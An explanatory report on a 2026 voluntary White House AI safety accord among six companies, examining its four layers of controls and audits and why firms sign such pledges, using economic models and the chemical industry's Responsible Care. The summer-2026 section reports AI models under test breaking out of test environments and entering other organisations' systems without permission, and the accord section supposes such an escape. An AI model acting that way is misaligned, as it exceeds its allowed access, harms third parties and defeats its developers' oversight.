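# Why AI developers and a chip maker sign a shared safety accord, and how competition limits what they promise

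## The September 2026 accord and who signed it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). US President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to monitor and control its most advanced AI models, to have people inside and outside the company check those controls, and to have a board committee oversee the results.

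The accord is voluntary, meaning that no law requires the firms to accept its commitments. Five of the six signatories are direct competitors racing to build the most capable AI models, and any one that takes more care than the rest may fall behind. The sixth, Nvidia, is best known for selling chips, while the pledge is about models. The accord therefore raises the questions of what such companies gain from a shared promise and how much their rivalry allows them to promise.

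The "super intelligence" in the accord's name is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the accord's commitments apply to models that companies are building and selling now.

### The companies in the room

A frontier developer, or "lab", is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Training is the stage in which a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model until it performs well. Deployment comes afterwards, when customers or the company's own staff use the model. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which AP noted is now part of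 SpaceX. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company instead of Sam Altman, its chief executive.

Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that AI training and deployment both run on specialised processors in large data centres, and that Nvidia's chips provide much of this computing infrastructure, so Nvidia is mainly a supplier to the other signatories. In September 2023, under President Joe Biden, Nvidia was one of eight firms that joined an earlier set of AI commitments, which seven companies had accepted that July. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight firms. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta attended a White House meeting on the regulation of frontier models in August 2026, according to Nolan's *Washington is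 keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

More companies attended the September meeting than signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several attendees who did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Reports do not establish why these companies did not sign, or whether anyone asked them to. Palantir had joined the 2023 commitments in the same group as Nvidia, so it, at least, had no standing objection to voluntary pledges on AI.

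### The summer of 2026

The meeting followed a run of safety failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then made further disclosures, according to *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), from the advocacy outlet Common Dreams. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

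These events divided the industry. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Amodei had called for slower development, while Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from such calls. Trump took a side before the executives' lunch that day, when he promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for "guardrails".

### What the text commits them to

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, late on 29 September. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it has one page of text and one page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, reproduces or closely paraphrases nearly all of the text.

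The opening principle is that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the published terms give no company a right to inspect another.

Four "layers of controls and audits" follow.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities (what they can do) and their alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends), during both training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
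2. **An internal checking team.** A team with the authority to do so confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside body assesses the same thing.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and from the outside auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

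Suppose a model under test finds a way from its closed environment to the open internet. The controls in the first layer should block the attempt or raise an alarm. If they don't, the checking team has to find out why and get the fault fixed. The outside auditor gives a second opinion on whether the controls now work, and the directors hear about the failure from people other than the managers responsible for the model.

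This arrangement is weak because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with modest controls that work as designed could pass, and do better than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The accord doesn't set a minimum standard for the controls. Instead, the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

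The signatories close the accord by saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the sentence about codification as leaving open a tougher federal regime. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), emphasized that the text does not support immediate legislation. The wording is more tentative about regulation than the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in which companies treated regulation as forthcoming and intended their promises to last until rules on substantially the same issues came into force.

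Reporters chose different verbs to describe how firmly the companies bound themselves. In webindia123's report the accord "mandates" the four layers, Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish them, and in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) the accord "asks" each firm to adopt them. The accord's own wording, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), lists the duties as instructions ("Implement", "Empower", "Designate"), and in the final sentence the companies declare themselves "committed to doing this". That is firmer than "should", but it creates no legal duty. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who took part in the meeting, called the document a statement of principles and said the commitments were voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding".

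It is also unclear whether any companies that did not sign the accord will follow it. The signatories make claims about every company that trains and deploys frontier models, and Crowell & Moring observe that few companies train such models while a great many deploy them.

### What the text leaves out

The accord contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and NDTV Profit reports that it does not settle who chooses the external auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard also found no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company could satisfy the published terms by choosing and paying its own auditor and approving the standards that auditor uses.

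Several other things that a reader might expect in a safety agreement are missing from the published terms:

- **Thresholds.** No level of capability triggers extra precautions or obliges a developer to stop. Even the 2023 commitments had a scope clause, which limited promises about particular models to those more powerful than the company's current best.
- **Review before release.** No company has to show a model to the government, or to anyone else, before launching it. A separate voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June 2026, deals with government scrutiny of models before release.
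- **Limits on pace.** Nothing slows training or deployment, although Amodei had been asking for a slowdown and signed anyway.
- **Publication.** The auditors report to a board committee. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence, but they do not promise to show the public what the auditors find.
- **Chips.** The text has no terms on who may buy them, in what quantity or for what use. Nvidia's duties under the accord concern models, and its main business falls outside them.

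The promised meetings or government action could later close some of these gaps. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by four senior officials, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring describe its work as coordinating federal policy and reporting within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. That description does not include checking whether the six companies have kept their commitments.

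### How much of it was new

AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to, but did not say which company was doing what. Other sources give some detail. Many developers already have internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring, and Business Standard notes that they run their own evaluations and publish safety assessments. The 2023 commitments included internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's June 2026 policy paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, counted the earlier White House commitments and developers' partnerships with a federal AI standards centre among the existing building blocks.

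Much of the first two layers, and some outside testing, therefore existed before the accord. The fourth layer may have required more than the companies already did. Zuckerberg told reporters that "we're going to have" boards independently review the auditors' reports, and the future tense suggests that at least some of the companies had not yet arranged this.

A commitment is strict to the extent that it requires more than a firm would do anyway. A company that already had the controls, the team and the auditor had to change little to sign, so its signature is weak evidence that it would accept a burdensome commitment. The accord was stricter for a company that had to build one of those layers from nothing.

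### Three kinds of evidence about motive

Outsiders cannot observe a company's reasons for signing, so accounts of them rely on the company's own statements, news reports citing unnamed sources, or analysts' inferences from the company's position.

Stated reasons are the easiest to check, although a check can confirm only that the executives gave them. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in what the labs build. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Customers, investors, voters and the president were all listening, and an executive who had signed mainly to placate Congress would have had little reason to say so. A stated reason can also be sincere but incomplete. The accord's declaration that the controls are critical to a safe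 future is even harder to interpret, because six companies signed it. All six were willing to accept the wording, but it may differ from what any one of them wanted.

Press reports can reveal reasons that companies and governments keep to themselves. Nolan relied on sources for her account of the August talks because Washington had not made its rulebook public. But readers cannot tell who is speaking or what that person hopes to achieve. An official who wants credit for a deal and an employee of a firm that lost the argument may describe the same meeting differently, and the reporter hears only from people willing to talk. Several outlets can also repeat the same anonymous claim, making it look independently confirmed.

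An analyst can infer a firm's reasons for signing without relying on its candour, by using its position, or an economic model of similar firms, to work out what it stood to gain. The most common mistake is to treat that gain as the motive. Nvidia's sales depend on the growth of the AI developers that buy its chips, which may be why it signed a document meant to calm public fears about those companies. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because AMD also sells AI chips and its chief executive attended the same meeting, yet AMD did not sign. An inference of this kind deserves more confidence when it also explains why other companies did not sign, or when a firm's conduct changed after its position did.

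## Signing to head off or shape binding rules

A firm forestalls regulation when its voluntary action keeps lawmakers from adopting a binding rule or leads them to adopt a milder one. The accord's timing suggests this explanation, because the companies signed after a summer of safety failures had given lawmakers new reasons to act. Whether this explanation is right depends on how likely a law was and how much it would have cost the companies.

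### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a polluting firm that bargains with a regulator while a legislature may or may not pass a law. If the firm signs an agreement, it bears the cost of the agreement for certain. If it refuses, it bears the cost of the law, but only if the law passes. A firm that cares only about average outcomes will therefore accept any agreement for which

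*V* ≤ *p* × *L*

where *V* is the cost of the voluntary measures, *L* is the cost of the law, and *p* is the probability that the law passes if there is no agreement.

The voluntary burden a firm will accept depends heavily on *p*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cost the firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. Refusing to sign then costs 30 on average, so the firm will accept a burden of up to 30. If the chance falls to 5%, it will accept no more than 5.

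The regulator should refuse any agreement that offers less protection than it can expect by waiting for a law. Suppose the law would deliver 100 units of protection at a cost to the firm of 1 per unit, while the firm could deliver each unit for 0.6 if it chose its own methods. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the regulator can expect 30 units by waiting, and the firm can expect costs of 30. The firm could supply up to 50 units voluntarily for the same amount, so any agreement between 30 and 50 units suits both sides, and their bargaining strength decides where they settle. At a 5% chance, the range shrinks to between 5 and about 8 units.

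In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists in their model when there is a single firm. Agreements were generally more demanding when a law was more likely. If a law was likely enough, the agreement could, but would not necessarily, reach the level of protection that is best for society.

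The formula holds only if signing removes the threat altogether. The accord could not do that, because it leaves room for later legislation and binds neither Congress nor the states. If a signature cuts the probability of a law from 30% to 20%, it saves the firm 10 on average, which is the most the firm should pay for it. *V* includes only what the firm would not have done anyway.

When an agreement covers several firms, each would like the others to make the cuts. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give the example of two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. Under the tax, each would earn 64. If each voluntarily cuts 2 units, both earn 96. If one firm refuses, it still earns 100, and the other must cut all 4 units to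 meet the target, which reduces its earnings to 84. The second firm still makes the cut, because it would earn only 64 under the tax. The agreement succeeds with one participant and one free-rider, a firm that benefits from another's commitment without bearing the cost.

By this logic, the companies that signed the accord could have done so to head off binding rules even though Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, provided that six signatures were enough to satisfy the government. But the example assumes that a tax is certain to follow failure, and the AI companies faced nothing so definite.

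### When forestalling helps the public

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator bargains on the public's behalf. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, working paper 1998, journal article 2000), members of the public have to press for regulation themselves. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise, which means paying to inform themselves, coordinate and lobby. If they organise, both sides spend money to influence the government, which may then require further cuts. Finally, the firms compete in the market.

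Because campaigning for a law is costly, firms can head it off with voluntary measures worth less to the public than the law. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 40, leaving the public with 60. To prevent the campaign, the firms must offer measures worth more than 60, because voluntary measures also give campaigners a better starting point. With measures worth 70 in place, a campaign might cost only 35 and raise the total value of protection to 105, leaving the public with 70, the same as if it had not campaigned. The firms avoid a stricter law and the cost of fighting it, and the public is 10 better off than if it had campaigned against firms that had done nothing.

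How much firms offer depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If it is very hard, firms face no threat of a law and offer nothing. As organising gets easier, they offer more, but if satisfying the public would cost them more than fighting it, they may again offer nothing. Firms that coordinate can also prevent a law in some cases where firms acting separately cannot.

The public's gain depends on conditions that may not hold. Lobbying by one side must have little effect on how much influence the other side gets from an extra dollar of lobbying. If voluntary measures made it harder for the public to win a law later, firms could satisfy the public with less than it would have won by campaigning. Maxwell and colleagues also assume that the voluntary measures are binding, for example because firms have built them into their production technology, and that consumers can observe them.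 The accord fits these two assumptions poorly because it is unenforceable and contains no promise to publish audit results. If it persuaded voters not to push for a law and the companies then let its controls lapse, the public would be left without the safeguards or a law.

Even when the conditions hold, the comparison is between voluntary measures and the law the public would probably have won. Maxwell and colleagues show that lobbying tends to produce weaker rules than would be best for society, because a large public organises less effectively than a few firms. Voluntary measures can be weaker still.

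Maxwell and colleagues tested whether a greater threat of regulation produces more voluntary action by examining releases of 17 toxic chemicals across US states from 1987 to 1992. Releases fell by 40%, although no regulation required it. Their main measure of the threat in each state was membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might affect membership, they estimated membership from factors such as education and voting, and used that estimate to explain releases. States with more estimated members per person had lower releases per dollar of manufacturing output.

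This supports the theory but does not separate the fear of regulation from other causes. A state with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who prefer cleaner factories. A federal law made organising easier by requiring companies to report their toxic releases from 1987, but there are no earlier figures to compare with. The Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals allows a rough comparison. Their releases fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 22%. The programme carried no penalties, and Maxwell and colleagues suggest that it may have signalled a greater chance of federal rules.

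### How likely was a federal law?

In May 2026 the White House was ready to issue an executive order under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had each called him, according to Semafor reporting cited in Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). OpenAI had supported the order. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report based largely on unnamed sources, attributes the cancellation to Sacks's call and describes senior officials as surprised and unhappy.

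Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the access period had shrunk from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the order. Both versions made participation voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

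Some of the accord's future signatories had therefore fought a measure that would not have legally required them to submit a model. They may have expected voluntary review to lead to something stricter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Lennett quotes, argued that open-ended orders of this kind give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI. Delay was also a burden in itself, and executives had lobbied for a review of about two weeks.

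Pressure for more oversight continued inside the White House. Chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss AI risks and possible guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times report. But in mid-September Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", and he declined to set up an industry-funded regulator modelled on the one that oversees US brokers.

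On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more demanding alternative, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have blocked state AI laws for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

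Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It had not become law when the companies signed the accord, and Trump was rejecting new rules.

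A federal statute within a year of the signing was therefore unlikely, with a probability probably nearer to 5% than to 30%. At those odds, the bargaining model predicts an agreement that places little burden on its signatories. The accord fits that prediction because it has no penalties and no minimum standard, and the companies had already taken many of its steps.

The companies had also helped to keep the probability of a law low. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, another economic model of pollution control, treats that probability as the result of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. A company whose chief executive can phone the president can influence that contest with little effort, so it has less need to offer demanding promises.

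But Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may also turn to weak voluntary programmes because political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. If this explains the accord, the officials who wanted oversight took what Trump would allow. The companies would then have had few binding rules to head off, and would have signed because the president invited them to and the terms were easy to meet.

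The elections of 3 November raised the threat of binding rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, reportedly to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by the end of November.

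Trump can still veto a bill, and the Democrats' majorities fall short of the two-thirds of both chambers they would need to override him. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that two of three panellists at a conference on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, and the third expected only some federal movement. When the companies signed in September, the election was five weeks away, so some of them may have had the next Congress in mind. If they signed mainly to forestall binding rules, they should now be willing to promise more than they did then.

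### What state and European rules already require

Proposed state and European rules add to the threat of binding regulation, which a company may want to reduce by signing the accord. Once such rules are in force, signing adds less work because the law already requires some of it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties overlap heavily with the accord's first layer, internal monitoring and control, so a signatory that sells such models in Europe is already legally required to do much of what it promises in that layer.

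New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has some similar requirements. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, which are closer to the accord's third layer. A company that has to pay for a yearly outside audit under state law gives up little by promising one in the accord, which does not specify how often audits must take place.

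Two California bills from 2025 concern AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Rules like these would add to the accord's terms, so a company content to choose its own auditor would have a reason to head them off.

The federal government has worked to reduce the threat of binding state rules. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill on frontier AI. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

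Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. They apparently do not think the accord makes binding rules unnecessary.

### Signatories that ask for regulation

Some signatories were asking for binding rules, which is hard to explain if they signed to head them off. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June and called for mandatory national safety rules in September, weeks before it signed. Amodei has proposed a federal agency for AI. If a company expects to benefit from a law, *L* in the bargaining model is negative, and the company has no reason to give anything up to avoid the law.

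However, a company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. If a law would cost a company $100 million and its endorsement raises the chance of passage by one percentage point, the endorsement costs $1 million on average, and the goodwill it earns may be worth more. A company's conduct when a measure is close to adoption is better evidence of its position. In May, OpenAI backed the 90-day draft while Musk and Zuckerberg worked against it, if Semafor's sources are right. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly welcomed the June order. This conduct supports their stated position, but the measure was voluntary, and supporting it did not commit them to accept a costly law.

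Some officials suspect a commercial motive. Vice President JD Vance said that frontier companies "begging" for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would be a "moat" against competition. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm supports a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself.

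The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would exempt most small entrants, so the Act would do little to keep start-ups out. It could still favour a frontier developer with an established safety programme over one that had to build its own.

The six signatories probably had different reasons for signing. Meta and xAI seem the most likely to have wanted to head off binding rules, because their leaders reportedly opposed even voluntary government review. OpenAI and Anthropic may have seen the accord as a first step towards regulation they wanted, or at least did not fear. Both groups could sign because the accord's sentence about future laws was tentative. Reactions afterwards reflected these different hopes. Amodei called the accord a start, while Sacks presented it on X as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a declaration of "mission accomplished".

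### Replacing state laws

A company may want a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter, an effect called federal preemption. Preemption requires Congress to act, whereas a company trying to forestall a federal law wants Congress to do nothing.

Suppose complying with state laws costs a company 60, and complying with a federal law would cost 40. If the federal law replaces the state laws, the company saves 20 and should support it. If the state laws remain in force and their duties don't overlap with the federal ones, the company pays 100 and should oppose it. The same company can therefore sincerely campaign for one national AI law and against another with identical safety duties.

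Federal preemption of state AI laws has been hard to obtain. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to limit them without a new statute. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, maintains that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws.

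The industry's main argument is that inconsistent state laws are costly. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the December panel that some state laws require age verification while others restrict the personal information needed for it, Keith reports. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

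The accord is not a statute, so it cannot displace state law, but it could help a campaign for preemption by supplying a ready-made federal alternative. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. If Congress turned the accord's audit promise into law and kept that bar, developers would have a single audit rule based on terms they had already accepted, and states could not add a stricter one.

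Trahan's rewrite would remove much of this advantage. Under the "floor preemption" she outlined on 19 November, federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Developers would still face different rules in different states, so a company that wanted a federal law mainly for uniformity would have less reason to support the bill.

### A wish for predictable rules

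A company may also accept rules because it wants to know what it will have to do. The bargaining formula leaves this out, since it treats a 30% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 30. Frontier developers plan expensive training runs and product launches far in advance, so one that feared a sudden halt might prefer a certain loss of 35 to a 30% chance of losing 100, even though 35 is more than the average loss.

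Events in 2026 gave them reason to worry. In May, Trump cancelled a signing at the last moment, after executives had received invitations. In June, developers faced sudden restrictions on model releases. Executive Order 14409 let the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told CBN that this discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

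The accord does little to make government action more predictable. The companies make promises in it, but the published terms do not commit the government to leave their releases alone or to give notice before restricting them. Baker Botts reports that by late October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force was considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies. A wish for predictability therefore explains the requests for a national statute better than it explains why the companies signed a voluntary text, unless they hoped that cooperating with Trump would make him less likely to intervene again.

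## Reputation with the public, customers and investors

Even a company that does not fear new laws could have reasons to sign the accord, because customers, investors and people living near its data centres can all make its business harder. Signing may protect the reputation of the whole AI industry, or it may make one company look more careful than its rivals. These benefits call for different agreements, because a promise protects the industry best when every company makes it but sets one company apart only if some others refuse.

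### When one firm's accident harms the others

Firms share a reputation when outsiders judge them as a group. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture that herders ruin because each gains from adding animals while all share the damage. A firm that skimps on safety keeps the savings, but its rivals' reputations also suffer when something goes wrong.

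Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe two ways the damage spreads from one firm to others. Outsiders may be unable to tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at either changes what they believe about both. They may also find it easier to treat all firms alike. The US government, for example, could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up.

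Earlier studies that they cite found such losses on the stock market. When one drug maker recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell 1% as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made the recall.

But a company can also benefit from a rival's trouble. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study in which breweries multiplied in the states next to one that had banned alcohol. Once too many neighbouring states had bans, the number of local breweries fell because brewing had lost legitimacy. An AI company might likewise win customers after an isolated failure at a competitor, but lose them after a run of failures across the industry.

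### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a joint programme of safety codes and public outreach. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the programme as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry.

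Barnett and King tested whether accidents at one chemical firm hurt the others, and whether Bhopal and Responsible Care changed this. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and kept 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they looked at the share prices of the other firms in a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations.

Share prices move for many reasons, so they first estimated how each share normally moved with the stock market, using about 250 trading days before the accident. They then compared its actual return over five days with the return predicted from the market's movement. If a share that usually tracks the market falls by 0.5% while the market rises by 1%, its "abnormal return" is −1.5%.

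Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After the programme began, it was negligible. (The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period.)

The improvement came from a fall in the harm that members' accidents did to other firms. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than one at a non-member, and afterwards that difference disappeared. However, members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident, so joining gave a firm no benefit that outsiders did not also get.

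The before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure rests on few accidents. Other things also changed around 1990, although Barnett and King found no sign that investors were forgetting Bhopal. When they accounted for whether the firm at fault belonged to the programme, the general improvement after 1989 was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the programme mattered more than the passage of time.

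They think Responsible Care worked through communication. Its first code obliged plant managers to tell local people about the risks, and firms gave thousands of plant tours. But the study did not measure how much any firm communicated, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A later summary of this research, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, likewise credits Responsible Care with raising chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern. The gain did not depend on members becoming cleaner, since several studies found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms.

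### Could the accord do the same for AI?

The summer of 2026 resembled the period after Bhopal in that failures at several developers merged into a single story. Gold (2026), published the day before the signing, had the headline *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, which referred to the technology rather than any one company. But AI users know the brands, unlike buyers of bulk chemicals, and press reports of the incidents named the developers, so some of the blame probably stayed with the company at fault.

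If Barnett and King are right about communication, the accord leaves out the part of Responsible Care that helped the chemical firms' reputation. Those firms opened their plants to visitors, though no outside auditors certified that they followed the codes. The AI companies have promised to use outside auditors but not to publish the findings, so worried voters may learn only that audits exist.

The accord also does little about one of the public's main complaints, the building of AI data centres near where they live. *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, a December Hindustan Times report on Meta's lobbying, cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans surveyed said they "strongly oppose" building AI data centres in their area, including around 40% of Republicans. The poll is only indirect evidence about trust in AI, because people can object to a data centre's electricity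 use or size while trusting the models it runs. It was also taken before the summer's failures.

Trump said the executives had agreed to ease this opposition by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs, AP reported. Those promises would address residents' complaints, but the accord includes neither.

Some experts were not reassured either. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

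### What a promise reveals about one company

A promise sets a company apart only if outsiders learn something new from it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when this happens, using the example of job applicants. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as earning one would take too much effort or expense for less able people.

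Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and half are careless, and customers can't tell them apart. A customer would pay 100 for a year's service from a developer it knew to be careful, and 40 for the same service from one it knew to be careless. Since it doesn't know, it pays the average, 70.

The government now invites every developer to make a promise that costs a careful firm 2 to keep and a careless firm 5. If customers took the promise as proof of care, a careless firm could spend 5 to raise its price from 40 to 100, so it would sign too. Because every developer would sign, customers would learn nothing from the promise and would keep paying 70.

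A stricter promise might require published audits and a halt to releases until the developer had fixed every fault. Suppose this costs a careful firm 20 and a careless firm 80. The careful firm signs and keeps 80 after its costs, more than the 40 it would get if customers thought it careless. The careless firm would keep only 20 if it signed, so it stays out and accepts 40. The promise works as a signal because it costs the careful firm less than the 60 that a good reputation is worth, and costs the careless firm more.

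Firms may still sign a promise even when customers learn nothing from it. If customers would take a refusal as a sign of carelessness, refusing would cut a firm's price from 70 to 40, so both kinds of firm would rather pay the 2 or 5 that signing costs them.

As published in September, the accord was close to a promise that any company could easily make. The companies were already taking some of its steps, there was no test for admission, and leaders who disagree sharply about how much caution AI needs all signed it. Barnett and King add that a signal needs a credible check, usually by an outside auditor, and an audience able to reward or punish individual firms. The accord provides for an auditor, but each company can choose its own, and customers who never see the results have little basis for rewarding any firm.

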